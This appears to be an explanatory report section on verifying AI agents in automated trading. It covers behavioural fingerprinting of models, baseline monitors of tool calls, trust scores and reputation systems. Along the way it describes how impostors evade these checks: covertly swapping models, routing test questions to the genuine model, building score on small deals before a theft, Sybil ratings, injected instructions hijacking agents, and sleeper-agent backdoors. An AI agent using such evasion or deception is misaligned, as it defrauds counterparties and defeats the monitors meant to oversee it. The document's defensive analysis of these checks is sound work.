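Language models are bad at choosing at random. When Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked models 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly 53. A repeatable pattern like this is called a fingerprint, and the buyer can check one in four steps:

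1. It puts a set of questions to a copy of the model that it trusts, such as the developer's own service, and records how often each answer comes up.
2. It puts the same questions to the seller, about 15 times each.
3. For each question, it measures the distance between the two sets of answers.
4. It averages the distances and accepts the seller's claim if the average is below a threshold.

Bruckner's full set has ten questions in four languages, which makes 40 combinations. The questions ask for random numbers, letters, words, colours, animals and cities, for a favourite number and colour, and for a coin flip.

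The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It builds on entropy, which measures how unpredictable the answers are. If p(x) is the share of answers that are x, the entropy of the distribution P, in bits, is

H(P) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

and the divergence between two distributions P and Q is

JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2

The first term is the entropy of both models' answers mixed in equal parts, and the second is the average of their separate entropies. The divergence is 0 if the models' answers have the same distribution, because mixing them changes nothing, and 1 if the models never give the same answer. A model that says "heads" 90 percent of the time and one that says it 50 percent of the time have a divergence of about 0.15.

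Bruckner tested 165 models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. The study split each model's answers into two halves and compared the halves with each other and with those of the other 164 models. The median distance was 0.14 between halves from the same model and 0.46 between different models. The equal error rate, measured at the threshold where the test rejects genuine models as often as it accepts impostors, was 7.3 percent with all 40 combinations and 10.6 percent with eight, or about 120 one-token answers.

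Asking 120 questions one after another would take a minute at half a second per answer, so a buyer with two seconds would have to send them all at once. Even twice as many questions cost a few cents at most.

The conditions favoured the test because both halves came from the same period and the same mix of providers. When Bruckner took the reference from one provider and tested the same model at another, the chance that a genuine match scored closer than an impostor fell from 97 to 88 percent. Providers may compress or update a model, and the test can't distinguish a permitted change from fraud.

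Bruckner also left out models that always reason before they answer, because their answers come from a different process. This excludes some leading models of late 2026. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) could not switch off reasoning in Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol.

### Why most rejected sellers are honest

Suppose that 1 seller in 100 runs a different model from the one it advertises, and the buyer tests 10,000 sellers with an error rate of 7.3 percent both ways:

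| | Tested | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest sellers | 9,900 | 9,177 | 723 |
| Impostors | 100 | 7 | 93 |

The test catches 93 of the 100 impostors, but only about 11 percent of the 816 sellers it rejects are impostors. The other 723 are honest. They are a small share of all honest sellers, who far outnumber the impostors.

A marketplace that banned every rejected seller would expel almost eight honest ones for each impostor. A buyer that rejects an honest seller and goes elsewhere loses only the $2 it would have gained from the deal. Acceptance is more informative than rejection, since fewer than 1 in 1,000 accepted sellers is an impostor.

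Testing the rejected sellers again would clear those that failed by chance, but an honest seller whose provider runs the model in an unusual way would probably fail every time.

### Tests on whole agents

The buyer always reaches the seller's model through a harness, the software that gives the model instructions and tools and carries out its actions. The harness can change the model's answers. According to *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a system prompt that a provider adds can distort a model's text so much that tests wrongly flag an honest provider for swapping the model. The paper instead compares how often a model calls each tool, which depends less on the setting.

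CAPTA identifies the model behind an agent by asking multiple-choice questions about preferences. A service presents the questions to a visiting agent as if they were a CAPTCHA, the kind of puzzle websites use to keep out bots. It then picks the model whose recorded preferences make the agent's answers most likely. When Yan and colleagues asked for a colour of the rainbow, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose red in all 20 trials and Claude Sonnet 5 chose blue in all 20. The wording affects whether a question distinguishes between models. Four models all chose the lion every time when asked for the most iconic animal symbol of Africa, but "Choose one African animal" produced four different favourites.

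*Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes LIDAR, a method that observes how a coding agent works on three small programming tasks, each set in two versions. One task shows whether the agent checks its own work. In another, a test fails once for a temporary reason, and LIDAR records whether the agent retries immediately, looks for the cause or changes the code. In the third, one of the supplied tests contradicts the instructions.

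A website can also identify a model without asking it anything. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier on the clicks, scrolls, key presses and pauses of agents that searched Wikipedia and shopped on Amazon.

| Study | Evidence for each decision | Result when the model is on the list | Result when some models are not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues, 25 bare models | 10 answers | 99.0% correct | With 30 answers, 90% of unlisted models detected and 95% of listed ones identified |
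| Yan and colleagues, 7 models in 4 agents | 10 answers; 30 answers | 94.1% correct; 99.7% correct | Not tested |
| Wang and colleagues, 24 models in 3 harnesses | 6 task runs | 91.4 to 98.9% correct | 85 to 88% of unlisted models detected and 71 to 76% of listed ones identified |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues, 14 models | One browsing session | F1 score of 45 to 96%, depending on the model and task | Better than chance for most models, but unreliable |

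(An F1 score combines how many of a model's sessions the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that model.)

The last column matters most to a buyer who deals with unfamiliar sellers, because a seller may run a new or specially trained model that isn't on the buyer's list. Without a "none of these" result, the test would misidentify that model as one on the list.

Differences between harnesses also make agents harder to recognise. The classifier by Lugoloobi and colleagues scored near chance when trained on one harness and tested on another, but 74 to 81 percent when trained on both. In CAPTA, ten answers identified Claude Sonnet 5 only 67 percent of the time inside an agent called OpenClaw, possibly because OpenClaw tells its model that outside content is untrusted. LIDAR needs a separate reference for each harness and assumes that the tester controls it. That suits a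 developer who suspects a model provider of cheating, but a buyer doesn't control the seller's harness, and two seconds is probably too short to set the seller six programming tasks.

*Whose Agent Are You?* describes MARK, a 2026 framework that combines an agent's behaviour on the page with the timing of its requests and details of its network connection. *FP-Agent* (2026) found that browser details such as screen resolution mostly reflect the computer the agent runs on rather than the agent itself. Three different agent products gave the same resolution on the same machine.

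Fingerprinting also helps attackers. Yan and colleagues and Lugoloobi and colleagues both say that a hostile service could use it. A service that knows an agent's model can choose an injected instruction that works on that model, so an agent that answers a stranger's test questions may be revealing its weaknesses.

### When earlier text changes the fingerprint

A model's answers also depend on the conversation so far. Tian studied resellers of model access that answer the first four turns of a conversation with the advertised model and the rest with a cheaper one, which cuts their bill by more than half. The cheaper model imitates the style of the earlier turns and so picks up part of the advertised model's fingerprint. When DeepSeek was substituted for Claude Sonnet, a classifier recognised it in 97 percent of ordinary conversations but in only 72 percent after such a switch. When the substitute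 was Claude Haiku, which comes from the same company as Sonnet, the rate fell from 87 to 54 percent.

Asking for random numbers still exposed the substitutes, but the test also rejected genuine models, because their answers changed after a long conversation. Gemma's usual random digit, for example, changed from 3 to 7. When the reference answers came from fresh conversations, the test rejected the genuine Claude Sonnet in 28 percent of long conversations and the genuine Gemma in all of them.

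Tian's remedy, LINEUP, compares replies to the same conversation:

1. The tester sends the whole conversation to the official model four times.
2. A classifier scores how typical of that model each of the four replies is, and scores the reply under test as well.
3. The tester ranks the five replies. A genuine reply is equally likely to take any place, while a substitute's reply tends to come last.
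4. The tester repeats this over several turns and combines the ranks.

After four turns, LINEUP detected 81 percent of the substitutes and wrongly rejected 5.6 percent of the genuine models. This took 16 calls to the official model, which cost about 45 cents for Claude Sonnet. The references must be recent. In an earlier run, Tian collected them two to four days late, and 3 of 24 genuine conversations failed the test.

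LINEUP suits a customer who has the whole conversation, but the buyer sees only part of the text that shapes the seller's replies. The seller also has a system prompt and may have exchanged messages with its principal and suppliers. The buyer can't send this hidden text to a reference model, so it can't tell whether an unusual answer comes from a different model or from the hidden text.

### The same agent as last time

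Suppose the buyer returns after a week and wants to know whether this is the same seller that delivered properly before. According to *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a language model keeps no memory between calls, so the agent's identity has to be rebuilt each time from stored text. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) describes that text as a prompt defining the agent, plus further context and records of earlier exchanges. Anyone who copies the text and runs the same model gets an agent with the same habits. The original agent's answers also vary between runs, so a small difference doesn't show that the agent has changed.

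Testing an agent's memory is more promising than testing its habits. *The Situated Identity Test* (2026) considers agents that share a public profile but have different histories. If a tester asks where the agent found the best matcha near Kyoto's Kamo River, an imitator that knows only the profile can invent a plausible tea shop, but it doesn't know which one the agent found. A buyer could ask a seller about their last order in the same way. This would catch an imitator that has read only the seller's public description, but not a thief who has copied the seller's memory. A signature from the same key as last time is quicker to check and harder to guess than an answer about the order.

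Behavioural biometrics, which recognise someone by habits such as typing rhythm or mouse movement, work better for people than for agents. Lugoloobi and colleagues cite earlier research which found that these signals reflect how a person's nerves and muscles work, so a thief who steals a password doesn't also get the signals. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a person has one body, which persists between logins and is hard to clone. An agent's habits are stored in files, and its owner may run a thousand copies of it at once.

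Bruckner's full test also wrongly accepts far more impostors than NIST allows for fingerprint and face recognition. NIST's limit is one wrong match in 10,000, while the test wrongly accepts 730 in 10,000 at its equal error rate. A stricter threshold would accept fewer impostors but reject more honest sellers.

To recognise a person's typing, a service needs earlier samples from that person. A buyer can test a selling agent at first contact, because all copies of a model share the same habits and one reference prepared in advance covers them all. For the same reason, the test can't tell apart two sellers that use the same model.

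### Noticing abnormal conduct

A monitor can check whether an agent is acting normally by comparing its actions with a baseline, a statistical description of its past behaviour. The baseline may cover which tools the agent uses, in what order, with what inputs and how quickly. The monitor raises an alarm when new actions differ too much from the baseline.

This works well when an agent repeats a fixed procedure. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learns the usual order of tool calls from an agent's logs. For instance, an agent that directs patients to hospital departments normally looks up and analyses the symptoms before it picks a department. *TraceAegis* raises an alarm if the agent picks the department first, or if it sends a patient with a painful foot to an ear, nose and throat specialist. In tests on a healthcare agent and a procurement agent, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal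 records for each, it reached F1 scores of 93 and 96 percent.

General assistants are much harder to monitor because their tasks keep changing. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) simulated 12 users who gave an agent different mixtures of email, calendar and file tasks. One monitor learned each user's baseline from 24 earlier sessions, or roughly 1,200 tool calls, and another learned it from the current session alone. Shavit compared both with a check that doesn't use past behaviour. In this check, a language model lists the tools and inputs the task needs before the agent reads any outside text, and ordinary code then compares every call with that list.

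The table gives the share of suspicious calls each method detected when it raised false alarms on 5 percent of normal calls. Random guessing would detect 5 percent of suspicious calls.

| What changed | Baseline from earlier sessions | Baseline from the current session | Check against the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person took over the account | 24% | 12% | 5% |
| The pattern of requests shifted gradually | 13% | 15% | 5% |
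| Injected instructions hijacked the agent | 7% | 11% | 76% |

The plan check catches many hijacked calls because they fall outside the task. It can't detect a new person at the keyboard, because that person's requests produce their own plans. It also interferes with legitimate work. In a separate test on attacks recorded with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, the strictest form of the check cut the attack success rate from 46 to 3 percent but flagged 40 percent of ordinary tasks. In a small trial with the newer GPT-5.2, none of 20 attacks succeeded, even without the check.

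A false alarm rate of 5 percent is also high for software. An agent that takes one action a second would set off 180 false alarms an hour.

Baselines need more history than a first meeting provides. Shavit's monitor for the current session started working only after 20 calls and did little better than chance in sessions of about that length. A buyer may receive only two or three messages from the seller before it has to decide. Baselines are therefore more useful to the organisation that runs an agent, or to a regular partner that can turn its observations into a running score, as the next section describes. But even within an organisation, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* found that current software for running agents doesn't keep baselines from one session to the next.

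A model update can make an honest agent look like an impostor. Bruckner's test needs a new reference after each update, and CAPTA treats an updated version as a new model, so someone must record 50 answers to each of 30 questions again. A monitor also needs a new baseline, and until it has one, it will raise many false alarms or miss real changes. The owner could announce each update in a signed message, but a thief with the owner's key could sign a similar message to explain away a sudden change in behaviour.

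An injected instruction causes the opposite problem. The agent still runs the same model, so a fingerprint test may find nothing wrong. A monitor can detect only the resulting actions, and a $200 payment to a fraudulent shop may look just like one to an honest shop. The same survey warns of backdoors that an attacker hides in a model's weights. These cause no unusual behaviour until a particular input triggers them, so a baseline can't reveal them in advance.

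### An impostor with the same model

The most serious objection to fingerprinting is that an impostor can run the model it claims to run, and the test will then accept it as often as it accepts an honest seller. Many models are free to download, and others are available to anyone who pays.

The effect on the buyer depends on how many impostors do this. In the running example, with 2 impostors among 100 sellers, the buyer loses about $2 per seller without a test. With Bruckner's full test, the results are:

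| Impostors that run the advertised model | Impostors among accepted sellers | Average result per seller tested |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 623 | $1.52 gain |
| Half | 1 in 92 | $0.18 loss |
| All | 1 in 50 | $1.89 loss |

The test makes a losing trade profitable if every impostor runs the wrong model, but the buyer loses money again once about 45 percent of impostors run the right one.

An impostor could forward test questions to the advertised model and use a cheaper one for everything else. Tian trained a classifier that recognised 98 percent of common test questions while mistaking 1 percent of ordinary requests for tests. Bruckner's defence is to keep rewording the questions, since there are endless ways to ask for a random colour, but the study didn't test whether rewording changes the fingerprints. An impostor can also train a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint,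 according to research that Wang and colleagues cite in their work on LIDAR.

Supporters of behavioural tests reply that the tests should supplement keys, not replace them. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* proposes combining four kinds of evidence: a hash of the model, a behavioural fingerprint, a cryptographic key and a record of who delegated authority to the agent. An attacker who takes over the body that certifies agents can certify a swapped model, and every signature will still be valid. A behavioural test doesn't depend on that body, so it may still detect the swap. In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, described earlier, signatures and certificates alone never stopped a substitution, which supports the case for a separate check on the model.

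The extra test helps more against an impostor trying to save money than against one trying to steal. A provider that swaps models to save money loses the saving if it runs the advertised model to pass the test. Bruckner similarly argues that imitation becomes less profitable the closer it has to be. A thief who wants the buyer's $200 can still profit, because answering 30 CAPTA questions costs at most about 14 cents. Against that thief, the buyer has to rely on the seller's key and on what it knows about the key's owner.

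## Trust scores that change with conduct

A key lets the buyer recognise a seller it has dealt with before, and their earlier dealings are some evidence of what the seller will do next. A trust score condenses that record into a number that software can act on:

1. After each dealing, the buyer's software records an outcome, for example whether the goods arrived.
2. An update rule combines the outcome with the earlier ones.
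3. The rule produces a number, often between 0 and 1.
4. The software compares the number with a threshold.
5. The seller gains, keeps or loses a permission, such as taking orders of up to $200.

Calculating a trust score takes almost none of the buyer's two seconds, but gathering the evidence is slow because outcomes aren't known until deliveries or complaints arrive. If buyers wait three days before they report a missing chair, a seller that makes one sale a second can make 259,200 sales before its score changes.

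### Counting good and bad outcomes

One simple update rule, the beta score, comes from probability theory. Suppose that a seller delivers with an unknown probability p, the same in every dealing, and that the buyer at first considers every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely. After r good and s bad outcomes, the buyer weights each value of p by how well it explains the record, which is p^r(1 − p)^s, and takes the average:

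score = ∫ p · p^r(1 − p)^s dp ÷ ∫ p^r(1 − p)^s dp = (r + 1)/(r + s + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The result is the share of good outcomes in the record after adding one imaginary good outcome and one imaginary bad one.

A stranger therefore starts at 0.5 and needs 18 clean dealings to reach 0.95. The buyer in the running example gains $2 from an honest deal and loses $200 to a theft, so it should buy only if the score is above 100/101, or about 0.9901. Reaching that score takes 100 clean dealings, and until then each purchase loses money on average if the score is accurate.

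After those 100 dealings, a single theft lowers the seller's score only from 0.990 to 0.981. The buyer loses as much as it earned from all 100 dealings, but if its threshold is 0.95, it would still deal with the seller.

The derivation assumes that p is constant. This is reasonable for a careless seller that loses one order in fifty, but not for an impostor, which chooses when to cheat.

### Giving old evidence less weight

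A forgetting factor makes the score react faster to changes in conduct. Before adding each new outcome, the software multiplies the counts of successes (r) and failures (s) by the factor, here 0.9. An outcome then counts as 0.9 after one more dealing, 0.81 after two and less than 0.01 after 44. During a long clean record, r settles at 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, which gives a score of 11/12. One failure then changes the counts to r = 9 and s = 1, which lowers the score to 10/12.

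| Record | Score without forgetting | Score with a factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| No dealings | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 18 clean dealings | 0.950 | 0.905 |
| 100 clean dealings | 0.990 | 0.917 |
| 100 clean dealings, then 1 failure | 0.981 | 0.833 |
| The same, then 20 more clean dealings | 0.984 | 0.907 |

The failure now lowers the score almost nine times as much. Forgetting also helps an honest seller that has fixed a fault, because it regains more than half of the lost score after seven clean dealings.

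But the score can no longer rise above 0.917, however long the seller behaves well, so a buyer that requires a score of 0.9901 could never buy from anyone. A factor of 0.99 raises the maximum to 0.9902, just above that threshold, but a seller that fails once then needs 460 dealings without a failure to get back over it.

Speed is also a problem, because at one transaction a second, a factor of 0.9 almost erases a betrayal in 44 seconds. The software could instead reduce the counts once a day, regardless of the number of transactions. A cheat that traded often would then keep its bad record for longer, but if it stopped trading, its score would drift back towards 0.5, the score of a stranger.

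### Five designs

Trust-scoring systems differ widely in the evidence they use, how they update scores and where they set thresholds. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit (2026), open-source software for controlling agents, scores each agent from 0 to 1,000. Its tutorial *Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring* explains the scoring. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) proposes a common format for trust scores in AGTP, a protocol for agents. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) includes a trust score in a wider system for identity and access. *Evaluating AI Agent Trust* (Guhathakurta, 2026) describes the trust levels that the security company HUMAN assigns to agents visiting its customers' websites. *DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses scores to find a hostile agent inside a team.

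| Design | Evidence and weights | Newcomer's score | Update rule | Effect of a low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolkit from Microsoft | Policy compliance 25%, security 25%, output quality 20%, use of resources 15%, dealings with other agents 15% | 500 out of 1,000 | Moving average | Revocation below 300 |
| AGTP-TRUST draft by Hood | Origin, attestation, past conduct, reputation among peers, compliance; no set weights | 0.40 to 0.60 out of 1 | Each issuer chooses | Each recipient chooses |
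| Framework by Huang and colleagues | Completed tasks, violations, credentials, feedback, unusual searches for other services; no weights given | Not given | Not given | Extra proof or a lower payment limit |
| HUMAN's levels, described by Guhathakurta | Identity, behaviour and verification; no weights given | Medium | Periodic review | Customers can restrict or block the agent |
| DynaTrust by Li and colleagues | A verdict on each message between agents | 1.0 out of 1 | Beta score with heavier penalties | Isolation below 0.3 |

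Microsoft's toolkit has the most detailed rule. In each of its five categories, it computes

new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × latest signal

This is the forgetting described above, but without the two imaginary dealings, so an agent with a clean record can approach the maximum score. In Docs.rs' *agentmesh 3.7.0*, the toolkit's code for the Rust programming language, an agent that starts at 500 and receives 16 good signals of one kind reaches 907, which is in the top tier, "verified partners". At one signal a second, that takes 16 seconds. One bad signal then lowers the score to 817, which is in the second tier. The code revokes an agent only when its score falls below 200, which would take 15 bad signals in a row from 907.

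Averaging over categories can also hide a serious fault. Under the tutorial's weights, an agent that breaks a security boundary at every opportunity but is perfect in everything else would end up near 750, in the second-highest tier. Microsoft gives no basis for the weights. Microsoft's *Trust and Identity*, another tutorial for the same toolkit, describes a related score with four components whose weights add up to only 85 percent. The thresholds also differ between documents. The "standard" tier begins at 400 in one tutorial and 500 in the other, and the tutorials set the cutoff for revoking an agent at 300 instead of 200. A company that adopts the toolkit should treat all these numbers as placeholders.

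A separate monitor in the toolkit catches some of what the average hides. It suspends an agent for 15 minutes after more than 100 tool calls in a minute, 20 failures in a row or 10 attempts to use something forbidden. An agent that takes one harmful action a second would stay under the first limit.

Hood's draft improves on averaging by letting a low score for an agent's origin or attestation dominate the total, however good the other scores are. Hood also warns against scores that mainly measure compliance with the issuer's own policies, because these show only whether the issuer trusts the agent. Policy compliance makes up a quarter of Microsoft's score.

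Huang and colleagues explain their trust score with an example instead of a formula. A payment agent starts searching for services that build profiles of users and triggers a few minor alerts by trying to reach systems unrelated to payments. Its score falls, and a central service marks it as having reduced trust. When the agent next requests a large payment, its credentials are still valid, but the payment gateway requires proof of a recent human approval or lowers the limit. Because a reduced score leads to a further check instead of a ban, a false alarm does less harm to an honest agent.

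HUMAN's trust levels depend heavily on identity. An agent usually earns a High level by signing every request with a key, though HUMAN may also give one to an agent that has a consistent record and is open about its identity. Guhathakurta reports that 5.7 percent of the traffic labelled as coming from AI crawlers and scrapers was sent under a false name, which is a good reason to reward signatures. HUMAN can still lower an agent's level for malicious behaviour, even if its signatures remain valid. This account of the levels comes from the vendor itself and includes no figures on how often agents at each level prove harmful.

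### What a score adds in a test

DynaTrust addresses sleeper agents, which behave well until a trigger makes them hostile. A small language model screens each message between agents and sends doubtful ones to a jury of other agents, whose votes count in proportion to their own trust scores and stated confidence. The verdict then changes the sender's score, α/(α + β). A safe message adds a weight w to α, and an unsafe one adds w × Ψ to β. The weight is larger for critical tasks, and Li and colleagues say only that the penalty Ψ is much greater than 1.

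If Ψ were 10, one unsafe message after 100 safe ones would lower an agent's score from 0.990 to 0.902, while the ordinary beta score would fall only to 0.981. But the same penalty would also apply to honest, clumsy agents. If the jury judged one in five of such an agent's messages unsafe, its score would settle at about 0.29, low enough for DynaTrust to isolate it.

Li and colleagues tested the system on teams of coding agents, using four software frameworks and five models, all old by late 2026. Ordinary tasks outnumbered attacks five to one.

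| Defence | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks completed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85.4% | – |
| Isolation after the first failed check | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

Remembering past conduct blocked hardly any more attacks than isolating every suspect immediately. Its main benefit was keeping honest agents on the team after a single mistake. When the researchers removed the changing scores but kept the screening and the jury, the system still blocked about 80 percent of attacks on average, while false alarms rose to about 7 percent. Most of the protection therefore came from checking each message.

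In a longer run, this tolerance delayed the removal of a malicious agent. Li and colleagues put a sleeper agent into a team for 100 turns and mixed 20 attacks into the work. They say a single malicious act is enough to make a score collapse, but the agent's score fell after attacks at turns 7 and 34 and then partly recovered. DynaTrust isolated the agent only at turn 69 and replaced it with a clean copy. A team that checks every message can tolerate that delay, but a buyer that relies on the score alone could lose $200 at each attack.

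### Where a newcomer starts

The beta score's start of 0.5 treats a stranger as equally likely to deliver or to cheat. In the running example, 98 sellers in 100 are honest, so the buyer could start from 0.98 instead. It does this by changing the imaginary dealings, with a good ones and b bad ones:

score = (r + a)/(r + s + a + b)

The buyer also has to decide how many imaginary dealings to use. With a = 0.98 and b = 0.02, a seller passes the buyer's threshold after two clean dealings. Setting a = 49 and b = 1 gives the same starting score but raises the requirement to 52 clean dealings. The right choice depends on how impostors behave. One clean dealing is enough to clear a seller if all impostors steal at the first opportunity, but no number of small dealings is enough if they wait for a large order.

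DynaTrust's starting score of 1.0 suits agents that one organisation has set up, but on the open internet it would give every new impostor full trust. Hood's starting range of 0.40 to 0.60 is safer, though a buyer that applied the threshold of 0.9901 would refuse every newcomer. HUMAN starts agents at Medium but counts limited market adoption among its reasons for a Low level, which could hold back a small developer whose agent has done nothing wrong. The starting score also determines whether a cheat gains by returning under a new name, which the next section discusses.

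A buyer can lose less on its first dealings with a seller by keeping them small. At the same 1 percent margin, a first order of $2 loses the buyer about 2 cents on average, while an order of $200 loses about $2. The smaller loss is a reasonable price for evidence about the seller, provided the seller treats large orders the same way as small ones.

### Earning trust on small deals and spending it on a large one

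An impostor can exploit that assumption. Suppose it sells data look-ups for $1, loses 10 cents on each and delivers 100 of them in 100 seconds. It has lost $10, and its beta score is now 0.990, just high enough for the buyer to place a $200 order. The impostor takes the money, delivers nothing and is $190 ahead. The more closely a score follows recent conduct, the faster this works. In Microsoft's Rust code, 16 successful look-ups would be enough to reach the top tier. The code has a field for the weight of each signal, but it sets every weight to 1 and doesn't use the field in the calculation.

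Weighting each dealing by its value makes the trick more expensive. If a $200 order counts as one dealing, 100 look-ups at $1 each count as half a dealing, and the score is only 1.5/2.5, or 0.6. To reach 0.990, the impostor has to deliver 20,000 look-ups, at a cost of $2,000. At one look-up per second, this still takes less than six hours.

One $200 theft would no longer pay, but the impostor can use the same score with many buyers before the first complaint arrives, and 11 thefts would cover the cost. A marketplace can prevent this by limiting the total value of orders that a seller has accepted but not yet delivered. With a limit of $2,000, the impostor would at best break even. A single buyer can't impose such a limit because it doesn't see what the seller owes to others.

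Scoring each kind of work separately also helps. Huang and colleagues propose that an agent's customers issue signed ratings that name the type of task, so a good record in look-ups wouldn't count towards selling furniture. Separate scores won't stop an impostor that builds its record on cheap chairs and then takes an order for expensive ones.

An agent can also keep a good record after its conduct changes, even if no one planned a fraud, because someone may steal its key or hijack it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* points out that an owner can build up a high reputation and then secretly replace the model with a malicious one. The new model inherits the score because the score belongs to the name and key. Resetting the score after every change of model would prevent this, but it would also make honest agents start over after each update, and the buyer would still need a way, such as a behavioural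 fingerprint, to detect an unannounced change.

### Passing a score to another company

At first contact, the buyer has no record of its own about the other agent, so any trust score must come from someone else. In the sample code of Microsoft's *Trust and Identity*, the answering agent supplies its own score, 800, while the two agents set up their connection. An impostor can claim any score unless the buyer checks it with someone it trusts.

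Hood proposes that an independent issuer sign the score, and compares such issuers to the credit bureaus Experian, Equifax and TransUnion. A bureau collects evidence from many lenders, computes a score with a secret formula and sells the result, and each lender decides which bureau to trust. The draft standardises the format of the score and deliberately leaves the formula to the issuers. Before using a score, the buyer checks the signature, whether it recognises the issuer, whether the score is between 0 and 1, and when the issuer computed it.

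For purchases, Hood recommends accepting only scores that are at most 30 seconds old, but the draft lets issuers take up to five minutes between updates, even for agents that make transactions. If an issuer takes the full five minutes, the buyer would find a fresh enough score only a tenth of the time. A score's date also shows only when the issuer calculated it. If the last batch of missing chairs hasn't led to complaints yet, even a score from ten seconds ago won't reflect it.

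Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, object to passing scores between companies at all if the evidence stays behind. In their example, a personal assistant agent pays a deposit on a flat and then hands the paperwork to a letting agency's agent. The assistant may have estimated how well the next action matches what its user wants, and it could easily attach that number to its request. But the user's conversation and the reasoning behind the estimate remain with the assistant. The letting agency's agent then has three options:

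- It can trust the number blindly and so adopt a judgement that another company made by its own standards.
- It can rebuild the judgement, which is expensive and often impossible without the user's original request.
- It can demand the evidence, which would expose one company's private conversations to another.

Bhatia and Neuman conclude that a score sent without evidence is worse than no score if the recipient naively trusts it. Without a score, the recipient knows it has to judge for itself, but engineers tend to treat a number as fact even when they can't check it. Bhatia and Neuman say a sender should either include a cryptographic summary of the evidence or drop the score. They don't know whether a summary can preserve the score's meaning without revealing too much, and suspect it may be impossible in principle.

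The argument is strongest for the scores they discuss, which estimate what one person wanted on one occasion. A record of conduct is easier to pass on, because much of it can be expressed as counts of events. Instead of a score of 0.990, an issuer could report that a seller delivered all 100 of its orders over $200. The buyer could then apply its own starting values, forgetting factor and threshold. The buyer would still depend on the issuer's definition of a successful delivery, and the figures would reveal something about the seller's business.

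A lender can check a credit bureau's scores without knowing the formula by comparing past scores with the loans that people repaid. A buyer could also test an issuer this way, though it would need several hundred purchases to tell a fraud rate of 1 percent from one of 2 percent. This might work for a large marketplace that uses the same issuer every day, but it doesn't help a buyer that has never encountered the issuer.

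### Scores that others can recompute

Signed ratings from customers would let a recipient recompute an agent's score without relying on a single issuer. In the scheme by Huang and colleagues, a customer signs a rating from 1 to 5, along with a task number and a comment, and the rated agent can keep the rating or publish it in a shared ledger. If the agent keeps the ratings, it can show the good ones and hide the rest. The recipient therefore needs a ledger that the agent can't edit, and some assurance that customers recorded the agent's failures there.

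HOL's *HCS-25 AI Trust Score*, a draft method for combining ratings from many sources, publishes every input and weight so that anyone can recompute the result instead of trusting whoever calculated it. The weights may still be wrong, and an impostor can use them to work out exactly how many small deals it needs to earn a high score.

In *Trust Without Trusting*, Kroehl applies recomputation to a related problem. A marketplace or group of companies publishes rules for admitting members, but outsiders can't see whether the operator follows them. Kroehl's Combined Evidence Protocol works in three steps:

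1. The operator stores the data behind the decision and records a hash of it on several blockchains.
2. A verifier downloads the data and checks that it matches the hash.
3. The verifier reruns a fixed calculation, which gives the same answer for everyone.

The calculation tests five conditions about the organisations that rely on the rules, and all five must hold. In the planned production version, at least 31 days must have passed without a valid objection, at least 101 organisations must qualify, and they must form at least four independent groups. No organisation may hold more than 10 percent of the voting weight, and no group more than 33 percent.

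This answers Bhatia and Neuman only in part. Others can check the operator's decision, but the agents' trust scores still come from a single registry, and the protocol takes such scores as inputs. Privacy also limits who can check, because at first only verifiers that have signed data-protection agreements would see the underlying data. Kroehl plans to replace these agreements with zero-knowledge proofs, but that stage doesn't exist yet. The registry holds only dozens of agents, and Kroehl acknowledges that its defences are untested under attack.

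Kroehl's system also keeps records of individual transactions, signed by both parties. From a complete set of these records, a buyer could calculate a beta score for a seller it has never met. But if a seller and an accomplice sign records of 100 sales that never took place, everyone who recalculates the score will get the same wrong number.

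## Reputation when identities are cheap to replace

A buyer that has never dealt with a seller could learn from agents that have by checking the seller's reputation, a record of its past conduct that several parties share. This takes a single request, so the buyer could skip the 100 careful purchases it would need to build its own trust score. But it then has to trust the raters too, and some of them may be the seller's accomplices or the seller itself.

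*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared record called Cairn. An agent checks Cairn for the score of another agent, a tool or a data source before using it, and afterwards submits a rating from 0 to 1 with reasons. Cairn combines the ratings using a version of the beta score and reports how much evidence supports the result. A single rating of 0 lowers an unrated agent's score only from 0.5 to 0.458. In simulations with truthful raters, the scores of unreliable agents differed from their true success rates by 0.017 on average.

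Cairn failed when liars made up about half of the raters, flagging almost all honest agents as untrustworthy. When liars were a clear minority, it almost never flagged an honest agent, even though the liars gave every agent a 0.

### One party with many names

In a Sybil attack, which Douceur described in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), one party can easily create enough fake identities to form a dishonest majority. If 100 honest customers have rated a seller, an attacker needs 101 new key pairs to outvote them, and software can generate those in seconds. Cairn accepts ratings only from holders of an access key, so its protection depends on how hard it is to get many keys.

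EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina published in 2003 for file-sharing networks, gives more weight to raters who are themselves trusted. It repeats one calculation until the scores stop changing:

new t = (1 − α)Cᵀt + αp

Here t is the list of agents' scores, which add up to 1. C contains how each agent divides its approval among the others, and p is the starting trust, divided among a few agents the operator trusts in advance. In each round, every agent passes a share 1 − α of its score to the agents it approves of, and the remaining share α goes to the pre-trusted agents.

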